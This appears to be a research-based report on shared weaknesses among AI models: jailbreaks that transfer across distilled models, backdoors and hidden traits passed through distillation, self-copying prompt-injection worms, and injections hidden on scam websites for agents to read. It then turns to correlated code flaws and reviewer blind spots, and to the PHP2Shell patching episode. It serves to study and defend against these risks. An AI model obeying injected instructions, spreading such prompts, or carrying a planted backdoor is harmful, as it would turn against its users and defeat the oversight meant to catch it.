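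Mathematicians call this a set-cover problem, and finding the exact answer can take impractically long for large groups. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate it by searching for an input that breaks as many of the remaining models as possible, removing those models and repeating. In the example, this method would choose input 1, then input 2 for model E and input 3 for model F, giving three inputs although two are enough. For six models, the estimate can be up to 1 + ln 6, or about 2.8, times the true number, even if every step finds the best available input. A real search can also miss inputs, which raises the estimate further.

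They applied the method to two pools of open language models, one of six and one of eight. They measured each pool before distillation, after training on outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean number of inputs needed to break every model, with SAR in brackets.

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
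|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 (0.543) | 3.072 (0.512) | 1.728 (0.288) |
| Eight models | 5.408 (0.676) | 4.072 (0.509) | 3.824 (0.478) |

The number of inputs needed to break every model fell by 47% overall in the pool of six, almost entirely after the Claude training, and by 29% in the pool of eight, mostly after the DeepSeek training. Even in the original pools, an attacker needed very few inputs to break half the models, on average about 1.2 for the pool of six and 2 for the pool of eight.

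Distillation could have lowered SAR simply by making each model easier to break separately, without adding shared weaknesses. But in a third pool, of ten small models, SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% after distillation on DeepSeek-R1, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%, so shared weaknesses probably account for part of the drop. How large a part is hard to judge, because a request is scored at the maximum if the search never broke enough models. A somewhat weaker model can turn such a failure into a success and sharply lower the mean.

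A simpler experiment separates the two effects better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 image-recognition programs of varied design on one teacher model's labels for handwritten digits. An attacker then needed substantially fewer inputs to break 85% of the programs, even though attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before. This supports their explanation, but digit-recognition programs are very different from language models.

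The language-model result also needs a comparison with fine-tuning that has no common teacher, since further training might itself weaken a model's refusals. The main experiments compare the pools only before and after distillation. The original six models were also base models without safety training, so some of the change may come from turning text predictors into assistants that answer requests more usefully, including harmful ones.

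All these models were open, and the main attack could use each model's internal probabilities, which a hosted service may hide. A model counted as broken if it complied with a harmful request from a standard test set. The experiments did not involve agents with tools, so they measure how easily a few jailbreaks can defeat several models' refusals, but not how many deployed agents one injection could control.

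### Traits that pass through distillation

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

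The same route that can carry a liking for cats could also carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Anyone who knew the trigger could use it on every student model that had inherited the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites laboratory work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student.

Subliminal learning in its original form requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences between the Qwen and OLMo families and found no transfer in either direction. For example, a Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights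 instead of the weights themselves. If that is right, developers who retrain all the weights may face less risk.

An attacker who designs the training data may not need the models to share a common base. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified the effect in *Phantom Transfer* and report that their version worked regardless of which model produced the data or learned from it. It survived 11 defences that filter or alter training data, including one in which another model rewrote every example. They recommend that developers also inspect the finished model.

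*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in eight new training tasks and describes a method that identified and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task. The hidden trait in those tasks was a preference for an animal, so the defence may not work as well against behaviour planted by an attacker. All of these results come from laboratories.

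### Prompts that copy themselves

An injected prompt can include an instruction to pass the prompt on, for example in the emails an agent sends. If the recipients' agents read and obey it, the prompt spreads like a worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, a demonstration that such prompts could spread through applications built on generative AI. The paper also describes a version that spreads between different agent frameworks without any human action.

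*AgentWorm* (2026) tested another version with five different models on a controlled testbed. A single message started it, and it remained after the agent restarted. The security settings that could have stopped it already existed, but they were off in every public configuration the researchers examined.

Whether a prompt keeps spreading depends largely on how well it transfers across models. Suppose an affected agent sends the prompt to c other agents before someone removes it, and a fraction q of them obey it. Each affected agent then affects cq others, and the outbreak grows only if cq is greater than 1. With 50 recipients, q has to exceed 2%. If half the recipients use a model that always resists, the prompt has to succeed on more than 4% of the others.

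The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 had transfer rates far above these thresholds. But each participant in that competition could see the conversation and tailor the attack to it, while a self-spreading prompt has to work in conversations its author has never seen. Agents may also write to the same few contacts repeatedly, so fewer than 50 of the recipients may be new.

These prompts differ from the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in ordinary computers and break into them, even if the victims don't use AI. The researchers tested the worm on a laboratory network.

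### Injections found on real websites

Researchers have found injections on real web pages, where AI agents could read them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google looked for them in a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, and that both Google and Forcepoint found examples. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the aims of ten newly discovered injections included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys.

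*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers raised both sites in the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, and hid instructions for the agents where human visitors would not see them.

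These discoveries show that people are trying to attack agents, but not that any agent obeyed a malicious page. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that earlier work had left the real-world impact unclear. Attackers usually can't know which model will read a page, so an injection that works on many models is much more useful to them than one that works on a single model.

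## Shared mistakes when the same AI models write, check and defend software

The weaknesses that AI models share can also spread without an attack on any model. A company may use one model to write a program, review the code and watch the running system for intrusions. Each later check should catch what the earlier ones missed, but the model may tend to overlook the same kinds of flaws it tends to write. If thousands of companies rely on the same model, the same kind of flaw can get through at many of them.

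### How a blind spot passes from one check to the next

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. For a programming task x, let b(x) be the probability that the writer leaves an exploitable flaw, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks that end with an undetected flaw is:

Escape rate = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

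The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss more errors on the tasks where the writer makes more of them. Multiplying the two average rates then understates the chance that an error is made and missed.

Suppose the writer leaves a flaw in 10% of tasks, and the reviewer and the monitor each miss 10% of flaws. If the three fail independently, 0.1% of tasks end with an uncaught flaw. Now suppose one task in ten is hard, and each of the three fails 55% of the time on hard tasks and 5% of the time on the rest. Each still fails 10% of the time on average, but 1.7% of tasks now end with an uncaught flaw, about 17 times as many.

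Some tasks are hard for everyone, so the covariance can be positive even if the three have nothing in common. Ghanem argues that a shared model makes it larger, because the model is unlikely to flag patterns it is likely to write. He cites research by Panickssery and colleagues in which models used as judges recognised and favoured their own text.

A company could test for this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. In the example, the reviewer misses 32.5% of the writer's flaws and 10% of others, a ratio of 3.25. Ghanem acknowledges that joint failure across all three roles is a hypothesis nobody has measured directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which many programs do the same job.

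### Twenty-seven students and 48 AI-written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This can make the system far more reliable than any single version if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

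In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, by checking 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

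The test for independence used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more of the 27 programs should fail on the same input by chance. If the failure rates are p1, p2, ..., p27, the probability that no program fails is (1-p1)(1-p2)...(1-p27). Subtracting this and the probability of exactly one failure from 1 gives the probability of a joint failure. The test statistic implies about 126 joint failures in a million inputs if the programs fail independently, but there were 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

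Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and had each one write a program from the 1986 specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and the researchers then ran these on a million random inputs.

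| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | About 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a single program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | About 40 | 131 |

An average AI-written program failed about half as often as an average student program, but groups of three AI-written programs that voted failed about three times as often as groups of three student programs. The number of joint failures doesn't show this because it counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. If failures had been independent, an average group of three student programs from 1986 would have failed on about one input in a million, and an average group of three AI-written programs from 2026 on fewer than that.

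One mistake explains most of the agents' result. Two of the conditions ask about the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is far larger when the points lie almost in a line. The voting results imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. These programs came from several agent systems and were written in all three languages, although none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

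The comparison with 1986 is rough because it uses only one specification and one program from each AI set-up. Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but could not remove those that two of the three shared.

Critics of the 1986 experiment, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed its result on a casual development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led team had also rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using programs developed by a method close to the critics' own. They also said they had never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work, only that calculations that assume independence may overestimate its benefits.

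### Voting among twelve models

A single specification might be unusually easy to get wrong in a particular way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, and the researchers discarded any that failed three basic tests.

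For each pair of solutions, the study compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, the expected number is 6 × 5 / 30, or one shared failure. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did. Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, which the formula doesn't account for.

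A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which would have raised reliability to about 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Counting shared failures can therefore understate how much programs have in common.

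The study left out the largest models, and the strongest ones it tested had less in common with the others. But contest problems favour independence between models because they specify exactly what the program should do. Real projects also have ambiguous requirements, which several models could misread in the same way.

### From wrong answers to exploitable flaws

These experiments count functional bugs, which make a program give wrong results for legitimate input. A program can answer every legitimate request correctly and still let someone take control of it by sending an overlong one, as the finger daemon did in 1988. Failure rates on random inputs are also a poor measure of security, because attackers choose their inputs. The agents' circle mistake affected 419 inputs in a million, but an attacker who knew about it could send one of those every time.

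Ghanem cites an analysis that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models. The models wrote vulnerable code at similar rates and made broadly the same kinds of error.

An attacker usually still needs a separate exploit for each of these programs unless their code is nearly the same, which is more likely when one model wrote them. Nogueira and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.76 (where 1 means identical) between C++ solutions from the same model, and 0.55 between solutions from different models. A reusable exploit is therefore most plausible where many developers ask one model for the same common component, such as a login page. In other cases, knowing a model's typical mistakes still helps an attacker decide where to look for flaws.

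Evidence on AI reviewers quickly becomes outdated. Ghanem cites tests in which trivial renaming in code changed GPT-4's security assessment in about one case in six, but GPT-4 is several generations old. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fully automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 unknown ones in real open-source software. That is a strong result, but success with planted flaws does not show how many flaws an AI reviewer would miss in code written by the same model.

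Ghanem recommends adding checks that were not trained on the same data as the model that wrote the code. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on many odd inputs and detects crashes. A formal proof shows mathematically that a certain kind of error cannot occur. Each check catches only the flaws it covers. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss a login check that accepts an empty password, because nothing crashes.

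### What a second provider adds

A company could also have one provider's model write its code and another's review it. The voting experiment partly supports this, since mixing models raised the captured share of the gain from 24% to 44%. The difference was smaller in the missile experiment. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

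Models from different companies can be very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors. Goel and colleagues (2025), who corrected for accuracy differently, likewise found that errors became more alike as models improved. According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models.

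Two papers from September 2026 looked for better ways to judge how independent models are than by comparing their providers. One of them, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. However, the test covered only 21 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real provider effect, and trading is very different from code review.

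*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers share wrong answers, though it did not test provider names itself. It proposes using file compression to measure how similar models' answers are, since two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. Across 38 models, pairs whose open-ended answers had less in common also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. A buyer could use such a measurement to choose a reviewing model, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

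The value of a second provider also depends on how the company combines the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer.

If only one of five models reviewing code reports a flaw, an engineer can still try to confirm it by triggering it. Code review therefore doesn't depend on a majority vote, and using several providers may help more than the voting experiments suggest, though engineers would have to check more false alarms. Extra providers make no difference if every model misses the flaw.

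### The choice of baseline

Any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that common baselines account for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question.

If two models are each right 80% of the time, every question is equally hard and the models err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If instead both models always get the same half of the questions right, and each has an independent 60% chance on every question in the other half, each is still right 80% of the time, but they are now both right or both wrong on 76% of questions. The extra eight points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

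Jo and colleagues reanalysed two sets of test results, one with 72 models and the other with 451, using a baseline that accounted for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But this baseline can also hide real similarity, because it infers difficulty from how many models fail. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, these seemed almost independent. The excess agreement appeared only after they added other companies' models, which showed that some of the supposedly hard questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's. For the set of 72, Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the lower agreement was a correction for question difficulty or a sign that the baseline was hiding real similarity.

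An attacker can use a flaw that every reviewer missed, whether the cause was shared training or a hard problem. Knight and Leveson observed that, in operation, it makes no difference why programs fail on the same input. The cause matters less to someone defending a system today than to a researcher, but it does affect the remedy. If the models share training data, a model trained differently may catch the flaw, whereas a problem that is hard for all language models needs another kind of check, such as a fuzzer or a human specialist.

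### What carries over from the debate about hiring

The term "algorithmic monoculture" comes from work on decisions such as hiring and lending. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each firm and still leave society worse off than separate, less precise judgements would. This carries over well to security, where companies may each sensibly pick the same top AI reviewer and then all miss the same flaws.

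Cohen and colleagues also explain how separately trained models can miss the same type of flaw. Suppose each training example has a 1-in-1,000 chance of showing that flaw, and several developers train on the same 1,000 examples. The flaw has a 37% chance of being missing from the data, in which case all their models may overlook it. Training more models on that data would not help, but using ten times as many examples would cut the chance that the flaw is missing to about 0.005%.

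Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against several objections, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theory. Critics fear that if all employers use one algorithm, a candidate it ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm, so the same number of people end up without a job. A runner-up at the first employer may also be the top remaining candidate at the next.

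That reply does not apply to security. Only one person can fill a given job, but an attacker can reuse an exploit on one company after another, so a shared flaw can increase the total number of break-ins. Their argument that bias is easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions does apply, because a vendor can similarly fix a flaw for everyone when all its customers run the same program.

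Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms uses more information than a single algorithm of similar quality. They suggest that combining them into one ensemble could do at least as well, though they doubt this is practical. In security, an ensemble of reviewers might catch more flaws than any one model. But if every company used the same ensemble, a flaw it missed could be present in all their software.

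## Whether separate defenders can patch in time

If every reviewer misses a flaw, it ends up in released software, and the remaining defence is to patch it before someone exploits it. Owners install patches at different speeds, so an attacker who has a working exploit early can reach most of the systems, while one who gets it later can reach only those whose owners were slow to patch.

### From discovery to installation

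A flaw usually passes through four stages:

1. Someone discovers it and reports it to the maintainers, the people who look after the software.
2. The maintainers write and test a patch.
3. They release the patch and announce the flaw.
4. Owners install the patch, each on their own schedule.

Exploitation can begin at any point after discovery. If it begins before the patch comes out, the flaw is a zero-day. Releasing the patch can also prompt exploitation, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work out the flaw. Such an exploit works only on unpatched systems, but nearly all systems are unpatched just after a release.

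Maintainers often share a patch in advance with the companies that package and distribute the software, so that owners can install it as soon as the flaw is made public. These companies agree to an embargo, a promise to say nothing about it until a set time. Popular software has many distributors, which makes the secret harder to keep. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none does is only 37%.

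### How fast the unpatched share falls

Let S(t) be the share of systems that are still vulnerable t days after the release. Some owners never install the patch, and f is their share, the unpatched tail. The others install it gradually, and h is the half-life, the number of days in which half of those who have yet to patch do so. Then:

S(t) = f + (1-f) × 2^(-t/h)

With a tail of 20% and a half-life of ten days, S after one day is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(-0.1), or about 95%. After thirty days, or three half-lives, an eighth of the other 80% is still unpatched, which is 10% of all systems. Adding the tail brings S to 30%. An exploit ready on day t can reach at most S(t) of the systems, and a zero-day can reach all of them.

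| Tail and half-life | Vulnerable after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10 days | 95% | 69% | 30% |
| 20%, 5 days | 90% | 50% | 21% |
| 20%, 1 day | 60% | 21% | 20% |
| 10%, 10 days | 94% | 65% | 21% |

Patching twice as fast barely helps against an exploit that arrives on the first day. To cut the vulnerable share to 30% in one day instead of thirty, owners would need to reach a patching half-life of eight hours, which is realistic only with automatic updates. Against an exploit that arrives after a month or more, the share of systems patched very late or never matters most.

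The formula assumes that everyone outside the tail patches at the same steady rate. It also treats every unpatched system as open to attack, though a firewall or an unusual setting may protect some of them.

### How soon exploits arrive

Code Red appeared 23 days after its patch and Slammer about six months after, but several recent exploits arrived much sooner. On 6 June 2024, the maintainers of the programming language PHP announced and patched a flaw that mainly affected Windows servers set to Chinese or Japanese. Attackers were using the flaw to install ransomware the next day, according to CDR.cz's *Útočníci využívají kritickou zranitelnost PHP*. Censys, a company that scans the Internet for exposed systems, counted about 1,800 infected servers at one point that month.

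WordPress, the most popular program for running websites, received a patch for a flaw called wp2shell on 17 July 2026. Elastic Security Labs' *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that exploit programs were public within hours and that scanning for vulnerable sites followed immediately. The Hacker News' *New wp2shell WordPress Core Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code* (2026) notes that only WordPress releases less than eight months old allowed the full attack. Because new versions can also introduce new flaws, sites that had not been updated for a year were safe from that attack.

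These cases are notorious, so they are poor evidence about the typical flaw, which attackers may take months to exploit or never exploit. But they show that defenders can't count on having even a day to patch. The first recorded attempt to exploit the two PHP flaws of October 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, came four days before the patch.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on web servers and generates web pages. About 70% of websites use it, including those built with WordPress, Drupal, or MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. A flaw in PHP itself can therefore expose a site whose own code has no mistakes.

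The first flaw occurs when PHP reaches its memory limit while building an internal record of the data in a web request. PHP jumps straight to its clean-up code and leaves the record unfinished. The clean-up code then treats the leftover bytes as a complete record, so an attacker who has arranged what those bytes contain can make the server run commands. In the second flaw, an error leaves PHP with a reference to memory it has already released, and PHP may use that reference when the same process handles its next request. Neither attack needs a password. The PHP team rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

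News reports disagree about who found the PHP vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and dates the discovery to the week of 19 October. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) credits OpenAI and the security firm Wiz. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card names the security firm Calif and says the firm built on a similar bug from 2004.

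The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, published a post-mortem on 21 October that settles most of this. The fullest summary is @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), and ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) gives the same main dates. The earlier bug dates from 2024, not 2004. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz contributed. The timeline below adds observations by Amazon and by Fastly, which delivers and protects websites.

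| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer working for the Foundation notices the memory problem |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports another way to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack |
| 17 October | Amazon records an exploitation attempt on a decoy server |
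| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the patch |
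| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

The 2024 warning came out of an audit by the security firm Quarkslab, when the developer noticed the memory problem while fixing what the firm had found. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that a limited budget had restricted the audit to the most critical parts of the code. Nobody had yet shown how to attack the memory problem, so clearer problems took priority. Every proposed repair would have broken existing programs, let attackers crash servers, or required changes to extensions that outsiders maintain. The security team couldn't reach the consensus it wanted, and repeatedly dropped and resumed the work. The Foundation called this a structural failure in its decision-making and resources.

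Patching shared code is difficult partly because so many systems use it. A change to the core of PHP reaches most of the world's websites, so a faulty patch could have done more damage than a flaw that nobody knew how to exploit.

### The leak and the shutdowns

The embargo failed in several ways. A self-employed consultant posted the catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that copies of Calif's video spread after the company deleted it and helped people work out the method.

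Most likely, no working exploit was public before the patch, although anyone who saw the video knew that one existed. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* states that technical details and a working exploit leaked on 20 October. The post-mortem, however, describes only a leak of the numbers, with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score, followed by the video. A researcher posted what he claimed were full details and two exploits, but iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) could not confirm that they worked. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes the exploits that circulated before the release as non-functional.

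Chainguard's early release is harder to judge. The Foundation complained that the release let attackers study the patch while other users were still waiting for it. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that he had seen enough evidence of exploitation to justify breaking the embargo. Others involved dispute that evidence, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*. This evidence matters because an embargo protects people only as long as attackers don't know about the flaw. Amazon's 17 October record of an attempted exploit gives Lorenc some support, but Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system or how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

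Governments warned people before a patch was available. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised administrators to assume that every PHP installation they ran could be affected. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, suggested disconnecting applications from the Internet if patching was not feasible, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update at once or go offline.

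Many defenders chose to go offline. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took down their websites, and parts of Wikipedia went offline. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the site that carried its guidance on the flaws. Public services in Britain, Finland and Japan were also disrupted. Disconnecting a server protects it immediately, however long patching takes, but its users lose the service just as they would in an attack. PHP2Shell therefore interrupted government services in several countries before anyone had confirmed a break-in.

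### Counting the servers that remain

Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that about a week after the release, Censys found 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one, so about a quarter of the services with a known version had the patch. Over 60 million more did not show their version.

Several such counts from Censys allow a rough test of the patching formula. DonanımHaber's *PHP açıkları Türkiye'yi de vurdu* (2026) reports that 7.9 million services had switched to a fixed version after about two days. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* gives 9.9 million out of 42.3 million after five days, and Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 12.4 million after nine. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November.

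| Time since release | Still vulnerable, from Censys's counts | Formula with a 20% tail and a 10-day half-life | Formula with a 55% tail and a 4-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 81% | 90% | 87% |
| 5 days | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| 9 days | 70% | 63% | 64% |
| 29 days | Over 50% | 31% | 55% |

The figures in the last column come from the PHP versions in use. About 24 million of the services with a known version, or 55%, ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the project no longer issues regular releases. Among the rest, 11 million had the patch after five days and 8.8 million did not, which implies that the number of unpatched services halved about every four days. Neither version of the formula reproduces the fast patching of the first two days and the slow patching afterwards. Owners probably fall into at least two groups, those whose servers update automatically and those who have to find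 time to update them.

If so many services really do run outdated versions, faster patching by diligent owners would achieve little. The most common version, PHP 7.4.33, was still running on 6.7 million services almost four years after its last update. The PHP team made an exception and published fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but only as source code, which owners have to build into their own copies. Upgrading to a current version can break a site, so many owners put it off.

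However, the counts could be too high or too low. Censys relies on the version number that a server reports, but Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old version without changing its number, so some of the 32.5 million were safe. *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), a web-hosting company's notice to its customers, says that the company used CloudLinux, which repairs old versions, so its customers did not have to upgrade. The 60 million services that reported no version could include many vulnerable ones. Tom's Hardware notes that administrators switched off version reporting after the disclosure to avoid helping attackers, which also makes vulnerable servers harder to count.

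The scan data has smaller problems too. One server can host many services, so the totals are not counts of organisations. A newly patched service counts as vulnerable until the next scan. Censys removed about 850,000 services with version numbers that PHP had never released, because they were probably decoys. Estimates of the share of installations on unsupported versions also vary, from 55% in Censys's data to 73% in Tom's Hardware. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that teams relying on external scans had received misleading answers "in both directions".

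### Millions of attempts and few known break-ins

Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, recorded millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell within about a day of the release, but not all of these were attacks. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* describes about 250,000 requests over a day and a half from tools named after the flaw, sent from roughly 3,200 addresses. About a third of the requests were labeled as defensive checks. Attackers can use the same label, so the true share is uncertain, but the number of requests is clearly a poor measure of the number of attackers or targets.

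The first confirmed success was on a decoy server run by the researcher Adel Karimi, who recorded attackers extracting data from its memory and using that data to run a command. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed the compromise of a WordPress site by 30 October. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, announced that attackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a European government, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they had got in.

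The security firm Dream later reported more serious findings: a group with suspected links to China had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto firewalls and a server that managed them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks*, the group used PHP2Shell to get in and a second flaw, in the core of Linux, to gain full privileges. Palo Alto confirmed the findings and estimated that about 0.02% of its customers' devices had management pages open to the Internet and were affected.

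From 30 October, attackers also used PHP2Shell against gateways made by Check Point, another security company, first in Israel and then in several other countries. Check Point said several dozen customers were affected, according to *Hakerët shfrytëzojnë dobësitë PHP2Shell në pajisjet Check Point* (2026). That article and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks* (2026) both report that in some cases the attackers went on to erase data on the victims' servers. Check Point had released its fix about a week before the attacks began, according to Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Check Point Gateways to Deploy TSGA Backdoor* (2026), so patching within a week would have protected these victims.

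Several dozen customers is still very few compared with 32.5 million vulnerable services. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* suggests that address randomisation is the likely reason. Randomisation probably did stop crude exploits, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PHP2Shell can be used to leak memory, which defeats it. IlSoftware.it's *PHP2Shell supera anche ASLR* (2026) describes an exploit built by the security company VulnCheck that leaks memory and then takes over the server with randomisation switched on.

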